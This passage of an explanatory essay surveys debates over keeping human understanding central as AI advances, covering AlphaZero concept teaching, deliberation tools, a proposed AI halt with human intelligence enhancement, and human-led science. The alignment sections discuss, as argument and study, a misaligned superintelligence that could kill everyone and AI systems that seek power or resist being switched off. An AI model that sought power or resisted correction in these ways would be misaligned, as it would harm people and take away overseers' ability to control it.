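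AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, is a harder case because its knowledge is stored in a neural network. It learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers could still accurately recover many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to players.

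When AlphaZero chooses a line of play, it rejects others. The researchers compared the network's activity along the chosen line, z⁺, with its activity along a rejected one, z⁻. They searched for the simplest direction v in which the chosen line scores at least as high at every step:

minimise Σ|v_i| subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻.

Each such direction is a candidate concept. To find out which were teachable, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate a concept, then tested it on new positions of the same kind. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games described them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did.

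The four grandmasters who took part were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the earlier version of the paper (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). Each player first tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

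| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, one player moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. This made a queen sacrifice work a few moves later. The player solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

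Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and it supports no more than that. It had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from players learning to look for odd moves in general. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but thirteen whole-number changes with this pattern imply a standard error of at least 0.3. That makes the gain at most 2.7 times its standard error rather than seven times, which is much weaker evidence. The study also did not test whether players retained the concepts or won more games by using them.

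The players never saw a name or description for any concept, and the researchers doubt that their own descriptions fully capture the ideas. Some players may therefore have learned a skill they could not put into words. That is a gain in human ability, but a scientist who could use a result without being able to explain it would not yet understand it.

### AI tools for forecasting, argument and deliberation

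Most current proposals concern ordinary judgment, and researchers have tried several kinds of tool on members of the public.

A forecasting assistant can supply what people tend to leave out, such as how often similar events have happened before. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with a language model to consult. Some people had an assistant designed to forecast well, others had one deliberately made overconfident and inclined to neglect base rates, and a control group had a weaker model that offered no forecasts. The two assistants helped about equally, improving accuracy by between 24% and 28% over the control group. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from talking the question through. When one unusual question was excluded, however, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident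 one by 29%.

AI systems may help people check arguments most by presenting the best case against what they are inclined to believe. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). People answered questions about a story they had not read, while two AI systems that had read it argued for different answers. They were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without any help. The AI systems could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. Disputes over policy or unfinished theories have no such text to settle them.

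In group deliberation, AI can show people where they already agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a system that does this. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a public question. The system drafts statements that the whole group might endorse, predicts how each member would rank them, and revises the leading one after the members criticise it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. A statement that everyone can accept may still be wrong, so this process helps people understand each other's views more than the issue itself.

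All three studies measured people while they had the tool or shortly after using it. Other experiments, on learning and skill, address whether people become more able or come to depend on the help.

### How long people keep adding something

The main objection is that people may improve on the machine only for a time, as happened in chess. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a match in which both players could consult a computer, much as Vinge had proposed five years earlier. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an open tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine mattered more than the strength of the player. But chess programs kept improving, and a person who overruled one became more likely to make the move worse than better.

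A team of a person and a machine can stop outperforming the machine alone even if the person stays as good as ever. Suppose the person corrects half of the machine's mistakes and wrongly overrules 2% of its good decisions. If the machine errs 10% of the time, the person fixes 5 decisions in every hundred and spoils 1.8, which is a net gain. If the machine errs 2% of the time, the person fixes 1 and spoils almost 2. The break-even point is an error rate of about 4%. Better training, or a tool that explains its decisions, can lower that point, but if the machine keeps improving, its error rate will eventually fall below it.

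Licklider conceded from the start "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone" and defended the partnership between people and computers as an interim stage. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own until 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. He added that the fifteen years might be ten or five hundred, but he thought they would be the most creative in the history of human thought.

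Nielsen and Carter reply that new ways of thinking would be worth having even if machines were better than people at every task. People still enjoy learning to play chess well, and the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study gained something even though no chess program needed their help. With this reply, Nielsen and Carter give up the claim that better human thinkers will always speed up research. If all that matters is getting a drug sooner, and a machine finds drugs faster without people, their reply gives no reason to involve people.

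The argument from choice is harder to dismiss. The rules of chess define winning, so a better player is one who wins more often. No such rules determine how much risk a patient should accept for a chance of a cure, or what a country should give up for cheaper energy. The right answer depends partly on what the people affected care about, so their role goes beyond catching the machine's mistakes. They also have to understand the options to choose well. Chess teams provide no evidence against this argument. But it justifies only as much understanding as people need for their choices, which is far less than a researcher needs to compete with a machine.

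### Whether companies will build such tools

People who want AI to strengthen human thinking may find that companies sell AI that replaces it instead. Suppose an analyst costs a firm $100,000 a year and produces work worth about that much. A system that replaces her for $20,000 saves the firm $80,000. An assistant that also costs $20,000 and makes her 50% more productive brings in a net $30,000. The assistant is the more profitable choice only if it more than doubles her output and the firm can use all the extra work. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that researchers and governments also put too much emphasis on machines that imitate people, and that workers lose bargaining power as a result.

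Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, answers that none of this is inevitable. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Simon Johnson argue that societies have repeatedly influenced which technologies inventors develop. Solar power, for example, became cheap after governments had subsidised it for years. But public policy has often encouraged firms to replace workers. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%, which makes replacing an analyst with software look more worthwhile than it is. Acemoglu would even out those taxes and put public money into tools that complement workers.

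It is uncertain how much research on the two kinds of tool competes. Nielsen and Carter wrote that augmentation and AI had often competed for funding and talented people. The interface designer Bret Victor (2017), who told them he opposed their approach, replied to a draft that he could not offhand think of any money diverted or any researcher torn between the two. He allowed that the two fields might have competed to be the dominant idea of what computers are for.

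The comparison to energy also has a practical problem. A government can tell a solar panel from a coal plant, but the same AI model can either tutor an analyst or replace her. Subsidies for augmentation would be hard to target, because so much depends on how people use a product after they buy it. Changing the taxes on employment avoids that problem, since it alters what firms gain from replacing people, whatever software they choose. It would not stop the analyst from letting AI do her thinking for her.

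## The view that human intelligence should be raised before AI goes further

Advocates of HIA think today's brains may not be good enough for at least one problem, alignment, whatever tools people have. Alignment means building an AI system that is far more capable than people and has aims that are safe for people to live with. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, want governments to halt frontier AI development first. During the halt, scientists would raise human intelligence, and the smarter people who resulted would then return to alignment.

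### Why alignment might need smarter people

Yudkowsky and Soares give their reasons in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think people could solve alignment in principle, but that it is far beyond today's researchers, who cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only feels right. Their example is alchemy. Knowing how to turn lead into gold, as nuclear physicists now do, should feel different from having a promising theory about it, but alchemists kept mistaking their theories for knowledge.

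In most fields, people can discover such mistakes and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at almost all kinds of thinking, would kill everyone if its builders got its aims wrong. If they are right, the first serious attempt to build one has to succeed.

Researchers who find alignment too hard often hope to hand it to AI. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a system able to solve a problem the best human researchers cannot would already be capable enough to be dangerous. They add that no one has correct solutions to compare its answers with, so researchers could neither train it for this task nor check what it proposed.

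People, by contrast, come "pre-aligned", since even the cleverest share everyone else's basic social motives. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks showed its effects. They suggest people one or two steps beyond Einstein might catch their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't.

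Einstein is an awkward example because he also spent about thirty years on a unified field theory that never worked. Even his ability did not come with reliable judgment of his own ideas, and nobody knows whether the two go together at higher levels of intelligence. The argument about checking also has a gap, because if enhanced researchers announced that they had solved alignment, everybody else would find their solution as hard to check as an AI system's. The case therefore depends heavily on the claim that enhanced researchers' motives give people better grounds for trusting them than for trusting an AI system.

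In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who moved from alignment research to human intelligence amplification (HIA), sets the goal at many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average. On a normal curve, about one person in a billion is more than six standard deviations above average, which would be about eight people in today's population. About one in a trillion is more than seven above, so there is probably nobody alive at that level. Seven standard deviations corresponds to an IQ of 205, which no existing test can measure.

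Benson-Tilsen chose this level because he thinks alignment involves philosophical problems that nobody alive today could solve in the few decades available. He would go no further because larger changes to human development carry more risk. He calls HIA the only way forward for humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares call it the most promising of several options but are very uncertain whether it would work.

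### Enhanced people, AI systems and brain emulations

In the third essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares the kinds of labour that could help make AI safe. One is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a person's brain detailed enough to think as the person does.

| Kind of labour | Human motives by default | Easy to copy and run fast |
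|---|---|---|
| Enhanced people with biological brains | Yes | No |
| Advanced AI systems | No | Yes |
| Whole brain emulations | Yes, if accurate enough | Yes |

An emulated researcher could be both sped up and copied. If each copy ran at a hundred times normal speed, a thousand copies would do 100,000 researcher-years of thinking in a year, while an enhanced person, however capable, would still do one. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, Yudkowsky and Soares gave uploading, another name for emulation, as their example of cognitive enhancement.

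Carlsmith adds that an emulation that fails to preserve a person's motives should count as AI labour. Benson-Tilsen thinks such failures are likely. Scientists know a fair amount about what happens in a neuron within a second, but almost nothing about the processes lasting more than five seconds that thinking also needs. The deeper brain structures that carry much of a person's values are more varied than the cortex and would take more work to model. Engineers would probably fill these gaps by trying changes until the simulation performed well, and could end up with a capable mind whose values were no longer human.

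He also worries that a partial success could teach people how to build dangerous AI. An emulation isn't limited by the size of a skull, and the features that make it useful for research would also make a bad one hard to contain. He prefers genetic methods because they start from a working human brain. But people enhanced this way would lack an emulation's speed, couldn't be copied, and would take years to grow up.

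### Why the halt comes first

In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No." They compare enhanced people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908 to compete with the Model T. A mechanical horse as fast as a racing car may be possible, but engineers would learn to build the car long before the horse. Even if a brain implant let someone download experiences and run ten computers at once, an AI system could do the same ten thousand times faster with a million computers.

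Advocates of human intelligence augmentation accept that if AI research effort keeps growing, a single rise in human ability will soon make little difference to the pace of research. They propose to stop the growth in AI effort. During a halt, human ability would again set the pace, and enhancing it would make a lasting difference.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that their plan cannot run alongside AI development, because they expect a large number of enhanced researchers to need years or decades, which an arms race would not allow. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI says it hopes governments will agree to hold back frontier AI "for a very long time". Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people who dislike enhancement can still support holding back AI.

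### How long the halt would have to last

If parents select an embryo in 2027, the child would be born in 2028 and turn 25, a plausible age for a new researcher, in 2053. The people the advocates have in mind would come later, because the embryo selection that clinics now offer could not produce them. In the discussion under his post *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen guesses that a strong genetic method could be ready within five or ten years with $200 million to $1 billion in funding. If that funding came in 2027, the first such embryos would date from 2032 to 2037.

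How long a halt this requires depends on when AI would otherwise match human researchers. An early estimate is mid-2028, when the extrapolations that Chan and colleagues cite place months-long AI research projects. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, gives a later estimate of 2050. That is when its median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives this century. The survey used a demanding definition, under which AGI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute suspects that its experts are underestimating progress.

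In the table, the two dates are 2028 and 2050, and the enhanced researchers have ten years to work, which is toward the short end of "years or decades".

| Embryos selected | Researchers aged 25 | Ten years' work done | Length of halt if AI would arrive in 2028 | Length of halt if AI would arrive in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2053 | 2063 | 35 years | 13 years |
| 2032 | 2058 | 2068 | 40 years | 18 years |
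| 2037 | 2063 | 2073 | 45 years | 23 years |

So the plan needs a halt of more than a decade even if AI arrives slowly, and of about four decades if it arrives quickly. A method that worked on adults would remove most of the wait, but Benson-Tilsen sees no adult method with a clear path to gains of this size. One commenter under the same post was more pessimistic than he is, estimating in what the commenter called a wild guess that useful enhancement would take about fifty years, against five to twenty for AGI.

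A halt also has to hold every year. If it had a 1% chance of collapsing in any given year, it would have about a 30% chance of collapsing within 35 years. At 3% a year, the chance would be 66%. Some arms agreements have lasted that long, but governments could check compliance by counting missiles, and software is much easier to hide.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about both superintelligence and human enhancement, warned in a 2026 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. Even a successful long halt would harm some people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes medical advances that could greatly extend healthy life, and someone who is 70 now would not live to see them if they were delayed by forty years. Better forecasts could help answer the factual question of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, but they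 would not settle how much a lower risk to future generations is worth to people who would die waiting, which is a question of values.

### If AI comes late

Benson-Tilsen replies that the timing looks hopeless only to somebody who is sure AI will come soon. *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) gives his rule of thumb. Suppose that some plan would end the danger from AI, and that extra money or effort completes it n years earlier. The benefit is roughly

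reduction in the chance of catastrophe = f · n,

where f is the chance per year that AI causes a catastrophe during the years saved. He puts f at a third to a half of a percentage point, so finishing ten years sooner would cut the total risk by three to five points.

The value of f depends on how late AI might come. Take a plan that would be ready in 40 years instead of 50, and let h be a constant yearly chance that catastrophic AI arrives. The chance that it arrives in the decade saved is

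(1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50.

With h at 5%, half the probability falls within the first fourteen years, but the decade saved is still worth about five percentage points. With h at 10%, it is worth about one point, and with h at 20%, about a hundredth of a point. On these grounds, anyone who leaves even a modest chance of a long wait for AI has a good reason to fund HIA, but those who are nearly certain that AI will arrive in a few years have little. These figures are for a plan that is certain to work once it is ready, and a plan with a one-in-ten chance of success would be worth a tenth as much. In *New cause area*, a post from March 2026, Benson-Tilsen concedes that some assumptions behind his earlier calculation are questionable.

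He agrees there that delaying AI is the top priority, but adds that people still need an "out", a way to end the danger for good. The value of a halt depends on what people do with it, and speed matters more if the halt is unreliable. If a halt has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, cutting the time it must last from 45 years to 35 raises the chance that it lasts long enough from 25% to 34%.

### Whether smarter people would speed up dangerous AI

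Enhanced people might choose to build AI instead of making it safe. Benson-Tilsen collects the arguments for this himself in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, though he does not believe all of them. He distinguishes "Red" AI research, which needs large training runs and a lot of money, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas and needs only ordinary computers. HIA would most speed up work that depends on difficult ideas, including Blue research. Red research would gain less directly, but its high salaries could attract enhanced people.

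Enhancement might help alignment research less. Researchers have few informative experiments to run, since the hardest problems may appear only in systems too dangerous to build. They also often have to understand one another's results before they can add anything. Enhancement might help regulation least, because legislators need time to understand a danger and negotiate over it, and most of them would be unenhanced.

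This is a particular problem for the plan to halt AI and then enhance humans. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its power use and chips, but they cannot easily find a few people with a new idea and some ordinary computers. The first enhanced researchers would grow up during a halt that worked against Red research but did not reliably stop work in the area where they were most likely to make progress.

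Benson-Tilsen replies in *HIA and X-risk part 1* with a "reversal test" taken from Bostrom's work on enhancement. He thinks making people less smart would not reduce the danger. If making them smarter would increase it, today's level of intelligence would have to be the safest one possible, which would be a strange coincidence. He also argues that good outcomes are harder to reach than bad ones, so they benefit more from extra thinking, especially when people get only one attempt. Smarter AI researchers might recognise the danger sooner, and there would be less reason to gamble on AI if millions of brilliant people were already curing diseases.

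The reversal test is weaker than it looks. Someone who believes AI is advancing too fast could well answer that having fewer brilliant AI researchers would make the world safer for now. Laws and customs have also adapted to people as they are, so a sudden rise or fall in intelligence could do harm. The argument about one-shot problems is stronger, but it holds only if enough enhanced people choose to work on those problems.

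A commenter doubts that smarter people would choose better problems to work on. The commenter first estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and argued that almost none of them work on the risks of AI. After Benson-Tilsen questioned the assumed world average IQ, the commenter lowered the estimate to several million, which barely changes the argument. If intelligence hardly improves people's choice of problems, raising it may produce harder problems without improving priorities.

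Benson-Tilsen answers that wise strategy requires both high intelligence and other traits that nobody yet knows how to measure, and that someone with those traits achieves more with a higher IQ. This is one reason he wants many enhanced people. If one person in a thousand has the other traits, independently of intelligence, a group of 10,000 would include about ten. Nobody can observe what enhanced people would work on until they exist. The nearest evidence is the careers of today's most gifted people, many of whom go into AI.

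### Whether AI could invent the means of enhancement

AI could also come first and help scientists enhance people. A commenter under Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* was surprised that he had left this out. If AI systems can do a century of biology in a decade, they might find in a few years what would take human laboratories generations. Carlsmith considers a limited version, in which a narrow "scientist AI" helps develop brain emulation or another form of enhanced human labour.

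Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. They write that "carefully targeted biotech-focused AI" might speed up the work, and the halt they propose is for frontier systems. But they argue that a halt would still be necessary even with AI-assisted enhancement, because the enhanced people would otherwise have to solve alignment under the pressure of a race.

How much AI could speed up cognitive enhancement depends on the method. Suppose genetic enhancement needs ten years of laboratory work, then about 26 years for a selected embryo to become a 25-year-old researcher. If AI made the laboratory work ten times faster, the total would fall from 36 years to 27, and work that began in 2027 would produce its first researchers in 2054 instead of 2063. Faster research would not shorten childhood. AI could bring forward a drug, an implant or an emulation by much more, since these methods could start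 with an adult.

Enhanced people could also speed up enhancement. Another commenter under the *Overview* suggested starting with a gain of two standard deviations and letting the people enhanced work out how to reach seven. This is a biological version of the software feedback loop, but each round of a genetic method would take a generation. A reply in the same discussion pointed out that even an adult who suddenly became much more able might need about ten years to train in a new field. AI developers can go through many rounds of improvement in that time.

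The better order depends mostly on whether an AI system can be good enough at biology to transform it while remaining too limited to be dangerous. AlphaFold's success with protein structures is a reason for optimism about narrow systems. But predicting structures is only a small part of the work, and a system that could plan a whole research programme would look much more like the general AI that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop. If people solved alignment first and then asked AI to enhance them, the strategic argument for HIA would no longer apply. They might still want to be smarter for their own sake, depending on their values.

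### Whether human motives are good enough

Carlsmith doubts that inherited motives offer as much protection as the plan assumes. The basic argument that an AI system would seek power is that power helps with almost any aim, and he thinks this applies about as strongly to human-like aims. People feel safe around one another mostly because no individual can take over the world. There are few historical examples of people who could have seized power at little risk and declined. People also don't readily let others switch them off or change their aims, whereas developers can at least try to train an AI system to accept this. Carlsmith allows that for some purposes an AI system's motives may be easier to shape than an emulation's.

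Yudkowsky and Soares concede that it is reasonable to fear a power grab. They would start with people who were already visibly kind, raise their intelligence slowly and put them in a well-designed institution. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* adds that people seem to have some chance of telling who is truly kind and who is somewhat sociopathic. Yudkowsky and Soares also want only a modest increase in intelligence, which they think would leave enhanced people understandable to everyone else. An emulation that ran very fast or existed in thousands of copies would not have these limits.

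Their safeguard fits adult enhancement better than the genetic methods that Benson-Tilsen favours, because nobody can tell whether an embryo will be kind. An institution could choose among the enhanced adults 25 years later, but those it rejected would be just as capable and free to work elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, since he considers it impractical and morally fraught to reserve it for good people. He relies instead on the well-meaning majority, who would also become more able and so better at restraining the few who are not well-meaning. That is a fair answer to Vinge's fear of a sinister elite if access is wide. Benson-Tilsen admits, though, that an early group of enhanced people might form a close community, share the same mistakes and persuade everyone else to trust it too much.

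Whether motives drift as intelligence rises is a factual question that researchers could study if the increases were small and slow. But no experiment can determine whether ordinary human motives are good enough for people with this much influence over everyone else. Someone who trusts people more than machines will accept risks from enhanced researchers that Carlsmith would want institutions to limit, even if the two agree on every fact about the brain.

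## The view that research must keep serving human understanding

Heidari and Mohseni, a computer scientist and a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that people should lead research even if AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient at the core tasks of science. They do not ask for a halt to AI or for cognitive enhancement. They grant AI this advantage because a case that relied on its mistakes would weaken as models improved, but they do not assume that AI systems share human aims.

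On this view, one essential aim of science is lasting understanding that people share and use for ends they have chosen. Science has other aims, such as prediction and cures, but a society could keep getting better at those while fewer and fewer people could explain why anything worked or had any basis for objecting to it.

### What people would have to keep

Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three abilities. Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim, along with its assumptions, methods and limits. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge the claim and, if necessary, reject it. Capability retention is the community's ability to still do the work without depending wholly on one AI system.

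Scientists in a field can understand a result without being able to assess it critically or do the work themselves. For example, epidemiologists might be able to explain every part of an AI-built model of an epidemic because the system explained it well, but be unable to spot an error in it or build another model if the company that made the system withdrew it. Heidari and Mohseni expect heavy reliance on AI to weaken critical assessment and capability retention most easily. The members of a scientific community must between them be able to check and contest its claims, and pass that ability on to new members, though no single scientist has to understand everything.

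Heidari and Mohseni argue that human understanding matters even if the answers are right, for three reasons. First, understanding is an achievement worth having for its own sake. Second, people who understand a system can foresee its failures and correct them. Third, collective self-determination requires that a society's members can decide together what to pursue, and people cannot contest what they do not understand. Heidari and Mohseni compare this to an election. Even if an AI system could predict the result with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

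Better AI would weaken some of these reasons more than others. Heidari and Mohseni accept that the practical reason would count for less if people could verify that AI systems were reliable and had safe aims. A reader who cares only about results therefore has less reason to agree with them as AI improves.

### A test for delegating research

They turn these reasons into a two-part test. First, researchers may hand a task to AI only if their field can still understand the results on its own, defend or challenge them, and keep the skills this requires. Second, judgments about which questions matter and what the findings mean must stay with people who are accountable for those judgments. Patients, funders and other affected groups have authority over the goals and uses of research, while researchers have authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretation.

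The test is whether mathematicians can afterwards explain the argument and use it elsewhere, whichever task the machine did. The mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, writes that he sees no good reason to let a machine prove Lemma 3.2 but not Theorem A. Heidari and Mohseni could agree, provided the proofs pass this test.

Suppose a university team wants a drug against an antibiotic-resistant bacterium that health authorities and patients have made a priority. An AI system ranks several thousand possible targets in the bacterium. A named researcher chooses one, gives her reasons, and is free to reject the top-ranked one. The reference list in the team's paper separates the works its authors have read and understood from those they only skimmed.

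The system then proposes simulating how candidate molecules bind to the target. The team can adopt this method once its members understand it well enough to judge whether it suits the problem. AI can then screen a million molecules, because doing the screening themselves would add little to the members' understanding. A doctoral student on the team still does some of the work without AI until she is competent, because AI help may leave her with weaker skills, as it did learners in experiments that Heidari and Mohseni cite.

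Checking results is the stage where the team can delegate most to AI. AI can rerun the analysis and correct a mislabelled axis by itself, but if it finds an error that changes which molecule looks best, the researchers have to understand the error before they accept the correction. They should also decide what the results mean before asking AI, because people who see a machine's interpretation first tend to drift towards it. AI can polish the paper after the researchers have written their own argument. At the journal, software checks the statistics, code and references, and a human reviewer whose name the editor knows judges the central argument. Another laboratory can use AI to replicate the result.

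Nobody can observe much of this. An editor, for example, cannot know whether researchers formed a view before they consulted a chatbot. Heidari and Mohseni therefore rely on examinations, talks and replies to reviewers, where people have to answer for their work without AI. Their own paper shows how much AI help the test allows. Heidari discloses that Anthropic's AI system Claude suggested the wording of the test and identified four of the five main objections to their principle. Their standard permits this as long as the two of them can defend the paper, which any critic can check by questioning them.

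### Verified and understood findings

Now suppose the drug works in trials but nobody can say how it kills the bacterium. Heidari and Mohseni call this a verified finding, a claim people have checked by methods their community accepts, such as replication or formal proof. It becomes an understood finding when members of the community can explain, defend and contest it. Bird would count the drug as progress from the start, while Dellsén would count it only once somebody could explain how it works.

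If AI produces verified findings faster than people can make sense of them, the understood share will fall. Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for managing the gap:

- Authors who report an AI-found result state whether anyone can explain why it holds.
- Authors whose argument depends on a finding that nobody understands say so.
- Funders pay for the work of explaining such findings, and universities credit it as research.
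- This work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that affect what people choose to pursue.

The rule about dependence matters because gaps in understanding carry over into later research. If 10% of findings have no explanation and each new result relies on five earlier ones chosen at random, 41% of new results will rely directly on at least one unexplained finding. If 30% have no explanation, the figure is 83%.

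Mathematics already has a large gap between the results claimed for AI and those people have confirmed. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined OpenAI's October release, which covers 372 open problems. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of them, and 42%, or about 156, came with a complete Lean certificate. At most, those 156 results could count as formally verified, but someone still needed to confirm that their formal statements matched the original problems, which nobody had done four days after the release.

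Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, a blog post from the day after the release, that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. One of them settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years working towards a proof. She found a strange new code at the centre of OpenAI's argument and called the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, for two of the claims she needed, it pieced them together from all over the paper.

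A certificate can also leave people unsure what it covers. In September OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, as a 166-page paper and a Lean version. Mathematicians trusted it because the Lean code compiled, but those who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) had learned very little from the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the code does not correspond to the written argument, which mathematicians had spent weeks trying to understand. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

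Heidari and Mohseni address their rules to scientists and concede that AI companies are not bound by them in the same way. They approve of companies that fund efforts to understand their results and release them openly with checkable proofs, but disapprove of releasing results faster than people can examine them. Aaronson also wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, but he rejects the demand that AI companies leave open problems alone. He argues that anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, and that nobody could enforce a ban once any subscriber can use a capable model.

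### Control without understanding

In *After science*, Evans and Duede write that a similar gap is opening across the sciences, as the human ability to control nature begins to outpace human understanding of it. In the past, curiosity led people to develop methods for understanding the world, and those methods often gave them control as well. They fear that if AI supplies control directly, scientists will lose some of the curiosity that leads them to new questions. That loss would matter even to people who want only results, because few developers have explicitly tried to build curiosity into their algorithms. Mathematicians' rush to decipher OpenAI's proofs is a small piece of evidence against this fear, at least for now.

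Scientists may also fail to notice what they don't understand. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe three ways this can happen. A scientist whose AI model predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy may think she understands the phenomenon. Researchers may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. And scientists may treat an AI system as neutral, although it reflects the assumptions of its developers and training data. Messeri and Crockett compare the result to a farm that grows a single crop, which is efficient but easily ruined by one disease.

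Some of Messeri and Crockett's evidence comes from experiments. People who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, though nobody had explained it to them. Students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated their own knowledge. The participants were not working scientists, and Messeri and Crockett leave open whether expertise protects against such illusions. If it doesn't, authors will sincerely label results as understood when they cannot explain them, which is a good reason to question authors in person rather than rely on the label.

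The computational biologist Matthew Carter adds in *The Legibility Problem* that people may lack the concepts to understand what AI systems discover. The systems might describe their discoveries in terms that match nothing in human science, or in a form that suits other AI systems. Carter contrasts this with metformin, a diabetes drug that people have taken for over 70 years. Nobody fully understands how it works, but it came out of a long series of human experiments, from herbal medicine to clinical trials.

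He argues that people cannot deploy a discovery they cannot interpret. This is too strong if "interpret" means understanding the theory behind the discovery. If a molecule came with a recipe, a dose and good trial results, doctors could prescribe it even if the theory behind it were incomprehensible. But a new theory of ageing that used unfamiliar concepts and came with no recipe for a treatment might be useless to them.

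Carter wants a "translation layer" of tools that explain AI findings to people, not a slowdown in research. The physicists who generalised Theseus's designs and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves show that people can sometimes learn from what a machine found first, although both groups worked with exact rules. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Stan Letovsky (2026) suggests that research on how programmers understand code could also help. He examined this in his doctoral thesis in the 1980s, partly by analysing what programmers said aloud as they worked. Since a Lean proof can be seen as a program, he hopes that some of the lessons will carry over to mathematics.

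### Lives lost to slower cures

The hardest objection for Heidari and Mohseni is that insisting on human-led research would cause avoidable deaths if AI could cure a disease years sooner. They reply that people can use a treatment before anyone understands it. Doctors relied on general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium, a psychiatric drug, without one. Under the four rules, such a treatment would carry a label and researchers would prioritise explaining it. Heidari and Mohseni add that using something nobody understands also carries risks, because people are less able to foresee or correct the consequences.

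This reply deals with delays in using a treatment, but research itself could still be slower. Suppose a funder moves a fifth of its research effort from finding cures to explaining them. With λ at 0.75, the search runs at 0.8^0.75 ≈ 0.85 of its former speed, so a cure that was ten years away takes almost twelve. If the disease kills 50,000 people a year, the delay leads to about 90,000 more deaths. The true figure could be lower, because knowing how one drug works often helps researchers find the next. Heidari and Mohseni admit that some loss remains and say that their reasons for valuing understanding justify it, though a patient waiting for the cure could reasonably disagree.

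This view allows an exception for urgent needs, in which researchers hand the investigation and its interpretation entirely to AI and leave understanding until later. The stakes must be exceptional, and the people affected, or their legitimate representatives, must decide democratically whether to use the exception. Researchers must disclose its use, and the results must get priority for later explanation. People still choose the goals and decide what the findings mean for them.

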